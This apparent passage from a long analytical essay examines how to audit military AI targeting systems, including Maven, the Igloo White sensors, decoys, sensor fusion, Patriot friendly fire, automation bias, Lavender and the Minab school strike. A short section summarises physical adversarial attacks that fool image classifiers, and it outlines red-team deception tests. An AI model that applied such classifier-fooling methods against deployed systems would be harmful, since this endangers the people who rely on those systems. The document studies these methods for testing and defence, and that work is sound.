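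Later comparisons with human analysts favored the humans. In a 2021 test that Air & Space Forces Magazine described, the AI alone had a precision of 44 percent and people alone about 85 percent. People whom the AI had told where to look exceeded 95 percent and finished in about one hour work that had previously taken more than five. In another set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, but the 60 percent may be the share of objects present that Maven identified, so the higher figure does not necessarily show an improvement. Both results are historical and do not show how well the current models perform.

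Maven has since grown, and its main software platform, Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An operator can select a detection, compare the available weapons and order a strike on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the platform with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. It also says the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. It documents gains in speed, volume and staffing, but none of these measures how many targets were correct.

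Accuracy matters more as the number of targets grows. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models and 5,000 afterward. At a 5 percent error rate, the number of wrong targets would rise from 50 to 250 a day. On the trail, the crowded link to the command post kept most detections, true or false, from leading to an attack. Maven removes much of that bottleneck, so more of its errors can reach the people who order strikes.

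The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, makes a stronger claim about accuracy. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists as an achievement that the program's models have improved to "meet or exceed" human detection. Whether this holds in a given operation depends on the objects, the images and how common the targets are. NGA has also begun to accredit imagery models against formal criteria and describe them on a standard form. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that two models had passed, one of them from Maven. Accreditation is a better basis for trust than a single accuracy figure, provided the form describes the test conditions and users check that their own are similar.

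Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm laborers on their way home from work. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

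A test of vehicle detection would count this case as a success, because there was a vehicle. An audit has to score separately whether its occupants were enemy fighters. Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. One disputed strike cannot settle whether the claim is true, but it shows why detection scores are the wrong evidence for it.

Someone also has to repeat the tests when conditions change. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The core rules supported testing in general, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, deciding when to retrain a model, or responding when its performance changed. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. A program office may do more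 than the rules require, so an auditor should ask each office which changes in sensor, terrain or target would trigger a new test.

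## Testing the system against deception

Unlike the weather and animals that set off sensors by accident, people adapt when bombs fall. Drivers can see which roads the aircraft attack, and at what hours, and change their habits. A detection rate measured on drivers who know nothing about the sensors may therefore overstate how well the system detects them once they find out. An auditor needs a separate test in which someone is trying to fool the system.

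### How deception changes the numbers

An enemy can hide trucks, simulate trucks that aren't there, exploit the attacker's routine, or make a failed strike look successful. The table shows how each tactic would affect the numbers from a system such as Igloo White if everything else stayed the same.

| What the enemy does | Trucks detected | Damage claimed | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides his trucks | Fewer | Less | Fewer |
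| Imitates trucks | More | More, or the same if sorties are limited | The same, or fewer if sorties are limited |
| Moves when or where aircraft are absent | Little change if the sensors stay on | Less | Fewer |
| Makes a failed strike look successful | No change | More | No change |

Hiding lowers the kill count, but it can also make the bombing look better by lowering throughput, the estimate of supplies leaving Laos.

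The effect of decoys depends on how many attacks the aircraft can make. Suppose there are 100 trucks and 25 decoys on the roads, and crews can't tell them apart. If the crews destroy a fifth of everything, they will claim 25 kills, of which 20 are real. If they have only enough bombs to destroy 20 targets, they will claim 20 kills whether or not there are decoys, but with decoys only about 16 will be real. A steady kill count is therefore no evidence that the enemy isn't using decoys.

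### What the Jasons expected

The scientists who proposed the barrier worked through many of these tricks before anyone built it. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), the Jason study behind McNamara's decision, said the North Vietnamese might develop countermeasures within a few months. The scientists thought the system was worth installing only if engineers kept improving it, because it would face "highly determined and ingenious human beings."

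The scientists expected the enemy to break up his road convoys. Their plan assumed 90 trucks a day in nine convoys of ten, with one strike on each convoy. If every truck traveled alone, the same traffic could require as many as 90 strikes. The enemy might also run a single truck up and down a road to confuse the system, although the scientists thought a real convoy would still stand out. He could drown out the sensors by leaving truck engines running beside them, but he would have to find most of the sensors and keep hundreds of engines running all day.

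Deitchman and colleagues worried most that the enemy could deliberately set off sensors to lure aircraft within range of hidden antiaircraft guns. They called this probably the most effective countermeasure and said it needed much more thought. They also expected the enemy to open new roads and, if necessary, to move cargo by bicycle and porter.

The scientists suggested adding seismic sensors to the acoustic ones, so that sound alone would not fool the whole system, and varying the codes and frequencies. Aircraft would photograph the area every few days to look for new roads. But they also saw that the Americans might not know whether the barrier was working. North Vietnam had supplies stored along the route, so even a successful barrier could take months to show an effect. In the meantime the Americans might give up on a system that worked, or the enemy might shift to other routes so gradually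 that nobody noticed.

### What the North Vietnamese did

The evidence is strongest for hiding and avoidance, which began before the sensors arrived. Deitchman and colleagues learned from intelligence briefings in 1966 that the North Vietnamese had built trellises over some roads and covered them with vegetation, though about 80 percent of the road length was still visible from the air. Drivers switched off their lights when a plane approached and could pull into turnouts under the trees, which in places were half a kilometer apart. There were already seven bypasses around Mu Gia Pass, one of the main routes into Laos. Aerial photographs and repeated sightings support this kind of evidence, which also fits the later discoveries of unknown roads.

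Avoidance also made early results hard to interpret. In Operation Cricket, spotter planes and ground teams had stopped all daytime traffic on one group of roads. The scientists could not tell whether the attacks had done enough damage to stop the traffic or whether the drivers found it easier to travel at night. A daytime truck count would have shown complete success in both cases.

The North Vietnamese had years to learn the Air Force's routine. According to Nalty, Colonel William Skliar, who ran Seventh Air Force's control center during the 1970–71 dry season, complained of "static tactics." Aircraft bombed essentially the same choke points at about the same time every year, until each looked like the moon with a road across it. Trucks kept coming because crews reopened the road or drivers went around. Skliar thought the repetition also helped the enemy decide where to put repair crews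 and guns. The fixed schedule also left a daily gap between afternoon and night patrols, when convoys ran at little risk.

There is some evidence that the enemy made failed strikes look successful. The 1966 briefings described road crews who left bomb craters unfilled and laid temporary bridges over them at night. The road would look cut in daytime photographs, although trucks were using it after dark. The scientists had only heard of these cases and did not say how many there were, so the cases show that the trick was known but not that it distorted the overall results.

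Evidence about the sensors comes partly from prisoners and defectors. Soldiers walking south received briefings on what sensors looked like and what to do about them. Their guides told them to whisper, walk quietly and cut firewood instead of breaking it. When soldiers found a sensor, they burned it, stabbed it with a bayonet or jammed it upside down into the ground. They seem to have thought the devices mainly detected sound, since their instructions didn't mention ground vibration. But these men were all foot soldiers, and truck drivers may have known more.

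The sensors also recorded people interfering with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tape, played to a Senate committee, of a work crew chopping down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches. These sources show that the North Vietnamese knew about the sensors and destroyed some of them, which would have reduced detections, but they don't show that anyone faked convoys.

The evidence that soldiers fooled the sensors is weaker. An account attributed to Major General Dinh Duc Thieu of North Vietnam says that soldiers watched for sensors as they fell and perhaps played recordings of trucks to them. The general was in a position to know, but the account gives the recordings only as a possibility, and even a definite account would show only that soldiers tried this. Recordings could fool a listener at the control center, but they would not have shaken the ground as a truck does, and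 most of the truck-counting strings used seismic sensors. Nalty also records dummy trucks along the trail, but these were meant to fool pilots, so they could have inflated the kill count without affecting the sensors.

The best-known stories about deceiving the sensors have the least evidence behind them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that soldiers herded animals along the roads and hung up buckets of urine to fool the sensors, but it gives no source for either story. Urine could have fooled only a chemical sensor, the "people sniffer," not the seismic and acoustic sensors that produced the truck counts. Animals did set off seismic sensors, but a herd would have needed the right timing to register as a convoy.

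A former target analyst at Nakhon Phanom, identified only as Mark, doubts other stories that soldiers moved the sensors or drove trucks in circles around them. Writing on The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a tour company's website, he argues that analysts would have noticed in the printouts if one sensor in a string had gone missing. He adds that pilots would have seen trucks circling by day, and that the roads were too narrow and cratered for trucks to circle at night. When a single sensor became unusually active, he says, analysts attributed it to a fault.

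His argument is convincing for those particular tricks, but an analyst would remember the signals that looked wrong and could have mistaken a successful imitation for an ordinary convoy. The argument also doesn't rule out the simpler method that the Jasons foresaw, in which trucks drive normally along a road, turn around out of range and come back. There is no documented case of this, but if ten empty trucks had done it five times in a night, a string of sensors would have registered 50 southbound trucks. Counting two and a half tons for each, analysts could have added 125 tons to their estimate of incoming supplies.

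The scientists were right about most of the physical countermeasures. The North Vietnamese built roads and brought in heavier guns. In 1966 the antiaircraft weapons in Laos were mostly machine guns, with nothing larger than 37 millimeters. Nalty shows that by the end of the campaigns they included 100-millimeter guns and surface-to-air missiles. The enemy also learned to clear mines. Major General Slay, the operations chief who doubted Commando Bolt, considered one type of antipersonnel mine the best he had, but Thieu said his men could clear it easily with grenades, thrown rocks or branches dragged on ropes.

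The electronic tricks the Jasons feared are much harder to find in the record. American planners had known since 1966 that the sensors' radio link was vulnerable to jamming, and they accepted the risk to avoid delaying the program. In September 1971 Task Force Alpha said the enemy had never tried to jam it. North Vietnam may have lacked the knowledge or equipment, or it may not have needed them because hiding and building roads worked well enough.

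### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

NATO published a count of the decoys it hit in Kosovo during its 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslav forces in 1999. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), aircrews reported just under 2,000 hits on tanks, artillery and other mobile targets. Assessors accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video or a later photograph. They validated 1,102 strikes, of which 25 (about 2.3 percent) had hit decoys.

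This is evidence that most of the validated strikes did not hit dummies, but 2.3 percent is a minimum because it includes only the decoys that assessors recognized. If they recognized half of the decoys that aircraft hit, the true number would be 50, or about 4.5 percent, and if they recognized one in five, it would be 125. Requiring a second source doesn't fix this, because a video of a bomb hitting a convincing dummy confirms the hit but doesn't show whether the target was a real tank. The article's author had also worked as a consultant to the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign and was defending the count against its critics. The Serbs also had reason to remove damaged vehicles to make successful strikes look like failures.

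Decoys can inflate the number of targets a military claims to have hit. *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Washington Post, August 2022) reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions for missile strikes. Ukrainian officials said the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. An American diplomat observed that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

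The figure of ten comes from the side that made the decoys, and Russia may have exaggerated for other reasons. But comparing claims with deliveries is a useful check that needs no access to the battlefield. When claims exceed the number of targets that existed, some must be false or count the same target twice. The check works only for equipment with a known and limited supply, and it can't detect false or duplicate claims until the total exceeds that supply.

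### Objects that fool image classifiers

A wooden launcher can fool a person as well as a computer, but researchers have also made objects that fool only the software. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign that a person would still recognize. The software they were testing classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car.

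Software can also be made to mistake a harmless object for a weapon. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed a plastic turtle with a specially designed surface pattern. A standard image classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles. In a targeting system, this kind of error would raise the count of targets, while an error like the one with the stop sign would lower it.

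Both groups knew the inner workings of the classifiers they attacked, which an enemy might not. The classifiers are also old, and neither was built for military use, so the percentages can't be applied to current targeting software. Testing against deception is still needed because a classifier can do well on ordinary images and still fail on an object designed to mislead it. An average accuracy score will not reveal this because the test images contain no such objects.

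### How to run a deception test

In one part of the test, a test team mixes unannounced decoys with real vehicles during ordinary operations on a training range, where strikes are simulated. Someone outside the operating unit keeps the list of which objects are decoys. The operators know that tests happen but not when, because people who expect decoys look harder. For each object, the team records whether the system detected it, identified it as a target, approved an attack and counted a kill.

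The test needs real vehicles as much as decoys, because operators could avoid every decoy by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose the team puts out 40 trucks and 40 decoys, and the system accepts 30 of the trucks (75 percent) and 12 of the decoys (30 percent). About 71 percent of the objects it accepted are real. If the enemy uses three decoys for every truck, that share falls to 45 percent, even though the system still accepts the same percentage of each. Because the share depends on how many decoys the enemy uses, and not on traffic as in the earlier example of false alarms, a test report should give results for several ratios of decoys to trucks.

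Small tests can also give false reassurance. If a system rejects all 20 decoys in a test, it could still accept as many as about 14 percent of decoys in the long run, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 decoys and no errors, that limit falls to about 3 percent.

The other kinds of deception need their own trials. To test for a predictable routine, the team studies past flights and then tries to move some vehicles through the gaps between them, while other vehicles move at random times. If many more of the planned trips than the random ones get through, the enemy can learn something useful from the routine. To test damage assessment, the team stages signs of damage at some sites where simulated strikes missed and checks how many the assessors count as hits.

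A red team, which plays the enemy, should see the system's reports so that it can learn which tricks raise the count and use them again. This is a demanding test, because a real enemy would usually know less. Drivers on the trail, for example, could see where bombs fell but not whether an analyst had recorded a kill. It therefore helps to run a second team that sees only the strikes. If the better-informed team is much better at deceiving the system, the system depends heavily on keeping its reports secret.

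Testers then have to repeat the trials after the red team has had time to adapt. If the Jasons were right that countermeasures might take a few months, a test at the start of a dry season would have been a poor guide to the system's performance at the end of it. Each new round should mix some of the old decoys with the new ones. If the system now accepts more of the old decoys, it or its operators have gotten worse, but if it accepts only the new ones, the red team has improved.

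### Whether a decoy counts as a partial success

An attacker could argue that bombing decoys is a partial success, because building dummy trucks takes enemy soldiers away from driving real ones. The Jasons took a similar view of countermeasures in general. One of their aims was that any change the enemy made to get around the barrier would bring him severe penalties. The Joint Staff later described the purpose of the bombing in much the same way.

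The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a destroyed dummy should be counted as a loss of enemy resources, not as a destroyed truck, because it removes no cargo from the road. If ten men took a day to build it, the enemy lost ten man-days of labor. The attacker has to weigh that against the bombs and flying hours used, and the real truck the aircraft might have hit instead. A cheap dummy that draws an expensive missile is usually a good trade for the side that built it. If the dummy also draws the aircraft over hidden guns, as the Jasons feared, the attacker may lose far more than the enemy spent.

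Decoys can still do the enemy more harm than good if they are expensive, or if he needs so many that building them takes workers away from the roads. An attacker who wants credit for this should estimate the labor and materials and report them separately. He should leave strikes on known decoys out of the kill count and, using the acceptance rate from the tests, estimate how many unrecognized decoys the count still contains and report that estimate with it.

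## Checking whether a second sensor or a human reviewer adds evidence

A dummy truck that fools a camera may not fool a microphone, so requiring two sensors to agree is a common defense against decoys and false alarms. Many targeting systems also require a person to approve each strike. Either check helps only if it can be right when the first sensor is wrong. Two sources err independently if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

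### How much agreement is worth

In the earlier example, trucks passed in 20 of 1,000 intervals. A sensor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate gave 18 real signals and 49 false ones. Suppose an officer adds a second sensor of the same quality and reports a truck only when both signal. If their errors are independent, both will signal for 81 percent of the trucks, or about 16. Both will give a false alarm in 5 percent of 5 percent of the 980 empty intervals, which is 2 or 3 of them. The share of alarms that are real rises from 27 to 87 percent, but the officer misses about two more trucks.

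Now suppose four of the five percentage points of false alarms come from thunderstorms, which trip both sensors at once. Storms alone will produce about 39 joint false alarms, and the remaining, unrelated errors will add almost none. Only about 29 percent of the alarms will be real, hardly better than with one sensor.

| Rule for reporting a truck | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
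| One sensor signals | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two independent sensors both signal | 16 | 2 to 3 | 87% |
| Two sensors that share storm errors both signal | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Three sensors that share storm errors all signal | 15 | 39 | 27% |
| Either of two independent sensors signals | 20 | 96 | 17% |

A third sensor with the same weakness makes the result slightly worse, because it misses some real trucks but still signals in every storm. If a shared cause produces false alarms in a fraction *c* of empty intervals, and each sensor adds a small fraction *e* of its own, then all *k* sensors will give false alarms together in a fraction of roughly *c* + *e*<sup>*k*</sup> of those intervals. Adding sensors shrinks only the second term. The last row of the table shows the opposite rule, which suits someone who wants to miss as few trucks as possible and is able to check many false alarms.

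Testers have to run both sensors on a road they know is empty and count how often both signal together. If they find 39 joint alarms where independent sensors would give 2 or 3, a shared cause, such as a storm, is setting off both. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, because each has a 5 percent false alarm rate whether or not storms cause most of its false alarms.

### Shared causes in combined systems

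Sensor fusion means combining signals from several sensors or other sources into one judgment. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media, and applies separate models to images and text. Using varied sources protects against some errors, since a cloud that blocks a camera's view does not affect a microphone. It does not protect against errors in a map, training data or an original report that all the sources rely on.

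The U.S. Air Force had a problem of this kind in October 1970, at the start of its bombing campaign against the four entry areas in Laos. After a week, the roads in three of the areas were heavily cratered and showed few signs of enemy activity. In the fourth, near Ban Karai Pass, the North Vietnamese appeared to be repairing the road and using it. The Air Force then discovered that the B-52s' bombs were landing an average of 1,600 feet northwest of the intended point. Staff found nothing wrong with the radar directions that guided the bombers. The error was in the charts that gave the target's position. After the crews moved the release point 1,600 feet southeast, the bombs hit the intended point.

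The radar operators and bomber crews could agree exactly on where to drop the bombs and still be wrong, because both relied on the same chart. Dropping more bombs didn't help either. Random misses tend to average out over the 66 bombs each B-52 carried, but a chart error shifts them all in the same direction. The signs of repair and traffic exposed the mistake because they came from the road itself. The staff could also compare the fourth road with the three other areas. If the enemy had happened to leave that road alone that week, the bombing might have looked equally successful there.

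Classifiers trained on the same images can also share errors. Lugo and Davis point out that AI systems often depend on pretrained models and datasets from outside suppliers, which can carry hidden flaws into the finished product. Two programs from different companies may therefore share a base model. An auditor needs to know what went into training each one to judge whether their agreement adds evidence.

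Fusion can also count one report twice. In the truck example, the odds that a truck is present before any signal are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A signal is 18 times as likely with a truck present (90 percent) as without one (5 percent), so it raises the odds to 18 to 49, a probability of 27 percent. A second, independent signal multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 49, or 87 percent. But if the second report is a copy of the first, perhaps because two agencies filed the same informant's account, the correct probability is still 27 percent. Software that treats the copy as new evidence will show 87 percent. Each report therefore needs a record of its original source.

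A subtler problem arises when one source determines where another is used. On the trail, some pilots searched roads chosen from sensor reports. A pilot who then saw a truck had good evidence that it was there, but pilots who searched only those roads could not discover trucks the sensors had missed. A pilot who expected five trucks might also have mistaken dark shapes for trucks.

Software can also detect something that no one else was watching. Shabibi reports that during the Barisha raid, most American surveillance was aimed at Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected the vehicle. This ability is a good reason to use the software, but in such cases there may be no second observation to check the detection against.

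### Patriot's friendly-fire incidents

The record of Patriot, an American air-defense system, shows why separate sensors matter. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success. These missiles were also easier to assess than the Scuds of 1991, which broke up in flight.

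The batteries also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

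The system had a second check, called identification friend or foe, that should have identified friendly aircraft. A battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Defense Science Board task force found that the version then in use had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

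Other radars might have helped, including those on surveillance planes and Navy ships. But the military could not reliably match one system's tracks with another's or share them, so a battery could be "very much alone." Its main link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. If every flight had passed within view of all of the roughly 60 batteries, the batteries would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify an aircraft, and two shootdowns would mean an error rate of less than one in a million. The true rate was probably higher, because most flights did not pass every battery. Even so, a very small error rate was enough for two of the 11 targets in the task force's account to be friendly aircraft.

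The operators did little to prevent this. The batteries ran largely on automatic because they were designed for heavy missile attacks, in which people might not react in time, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control and better data links. The data links matter as much as the added control, because an operator who sees only the battery's own classification has little reason to overrule it. The task force also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so it is unclear from these incidents how many deaths more human control would have prevented.

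### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. All had to watch the gauges and respond to certain events. Half also had a computer aid that usually alerted them correctly, but the experimenters made it miss six events and give the wrong instruction in six others.

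When the aid missed an event, students using it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person would help. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This fits the example of the two sensors in a storm, since both crew members relied on the same aid. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events.

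A military analyst has more training than these students and more at stake. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and automation bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not targeting officers, but the result suggests that a brief introduction to AI may prepare a reviewer less well than none.

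Working with software can also improve people's judgment, as it did in the 2021 imagery test. The AI pointed people to a place in an image, and they could see for themselves what was there. A reviewer who receives a conclusion, such as a name on a list, may have no comparable way to check it.

### The dispute over Lavender

According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, an Israeli military system called Lavender produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. His article *"Lavender"* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the war's first weeks. They also said intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and approved the system for wide use. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people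 on it were not militants.

Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was a mistake. The check could not catch other errors, such as the system confusing a militant with a male relative or another man of the same name.

The Israeli military denied the central claim in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

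The anonymous officers described what they had done, while the military described its rules, which some units may have ignored. The six accounts are serious evidence that quick approvals took place, but they can't establish how common these were. Records of the time spent on each name, the evidence each analyst opened and the number of names rejected could do much to settle the dispute, but neither side has published them. Even the 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the staff who checked the sample used information that the system had not already used.

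### What is public about Maven

Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one military AI system often doesn't apply to another, and Lavender and the Maven Smart System do differ. By Abraham's account, Lavender rated people, while Maven combines many kinds of information on one map. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports, from a Pentagon official's talk, that Maven drew on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources in the war with Iran.

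In 2024 the version at Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used 179 data sources, according to CSIS. That number doesn't show how many independent checks a target receives, because several sources may repeat one agency's database. The platform's large language models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections by its image models. If an image model has mislabeled a building, a language model that works from the label will probably repeat the mistake.

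Combining data in one system has benefits. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems by September 2026. A single map makes it easier to notice when two sources disagree, but it can also show a wrong entry to everyone at once.

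The best-known productivity figure comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. With the smaller staff, far fewer people may see each target. Commanders can use the time saved to examine targets more carefully or to process more of them, and figures for speed and staffing do not show which they chose.

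Little of the official evidence on accuracy is public. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven's object-recognition accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Poor visibility can also mislead a person looking at the same image, so human review may be weakest when the software is least accurate.

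The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programs, possibly because Maven was not yet a formal acquisition program. The inspector general evaluated part of the program, but the final report and its one recommendation, which remains open, are classified, according to the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the report contains good accuracy data. The Government Accountability Office found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 positions as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

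### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

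The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The label was years out of date, since a fence had gone up between the base and the school sometime between 2013 and 2016. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that people who reviewed the target with the same old information would have had little reason to question it.

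Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from human error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also blamed staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

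These accounts can all be true. If Maven took the label from the agency's database and a reviewer then checked the recommendation against the same database, the target's three apparent confirmations all came from one old record.

Better evidence was available. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils. Newer satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed because military systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This supports connecting more systems, provided they add new information rather than another copy of the old label.

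### How to test a reviewer

Dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of cases gives the average time they can spend on each one. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 targets in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, more than the entire 20-person cell in the Army exercises. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day at that pace takes about 104 people. Too little time is strong evidence of a weak review, but having enough time doesn't guarantee a good one, since a reviewer in the Minab case could have studied the outdated record for an hour and still approved the target.

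A reviewer's rejection rate is hard to interpret. A reviewer who rejects 1 percent of targets may be careless, or the system may rarely be wrong. Planting known errors among the real cases helps to distinguish these explanations, but the testers have to make sure no planted case can lead to an attack.

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 real cases and 50 planted errors, and reject 20 of the planted errors, or 40 percent. They also reject 30 real cases, and a later investigation confirms that 20 of those contained errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the 1,000 real cases contained about 50 errors, and reviewers missed 30 of them. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent, so reviewers could have missed between about 17 and 52 real errors. The estimate of missed errors will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to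 spot than the real ones. Some planted errors should therefore copy mistakes the system is known to make, such as using an old label for a building that has changed use.

The Pentagon's testing office notes that surveys are often the only way to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can help explain why a reviewer misses errors, but they are a poor way to count those errors, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong label does not know it is wrong.

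To measure how much the system's recommendation influences reviewers, testers can randomly divide them into two groups. One group sees the recommendation from the start, while the other examines the location and raw evidence and records a judgment before seeing it. If the first group approves 70 percent of the planted errors and the second approves 30 percent, seeing the recommendation early is leading reviewers to approve errors they would otherwise reject. If both approve 70 percent, the evidence itself is probably misleading or inadequate.

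Reviewers also need evidence that the system did not select, such as recent imagery, public records or a call to someone who knows the area. The audit should check how often they use it and what happens when it contradicts the system's recommendation. Three sources told CNN that Pentagon software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence before the Minab strike and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The system should record who dismissed each such warning, why, and what they checked first.

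## Auditing how a strike becomes a counted kill

After a reviewer approves a target and an aircraft attacks it, someone has to estimate what the strike hit and how badly, which the military calls battle damage assessment. On the trail, this assessment depended on rules for counting a truck as "destroyed" or "damaged" when a crew saw a flash or a fire.

### What counted as a destroyed truck

Nalty writes that in the first Commando Hunt campaign, crews could count a truck as destroyed if a hit from even a 20-millimeter shell stopped it, but a truck that a bomb had overturned counted only as damaged.

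All the AC-130 gunships, which claimed the most trucks, had 40-millimeter guns for the 1970–71 season. Their crews counted a truck as destroyed if one of these guns hit it directly, with or without a fire or explosion, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. No higher headquarters had ordered these rules, which came into use late in 1970, as the gunship fleet was growing, and lasted all season. The guns fired a new shell, lined with a metal that burned on impact, and the Air Force estimated that a direct hit would destroy a truck. So crews were reporting the damage they expected a hit to do, which they had not necessarily seen.

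By April 1971 the truck count was so high that some senior officials in Washington doubted it. Ballard (1982), in *Development and Employment of Fixed-Wing Gunships, 1962-1972*, recounts that a Seventh Air Force conference on April 28 concluded that the gunship crews were reporting honestly and accurately. Seventh Air Force still tightened the rules on May 1. From then on, a truck had to explode or keep burning to count as destroyed. A direct hit alone counted as damage, and a near miss did not count. One reason for the change was that bags of rice on a truck might absorb most of the blast.

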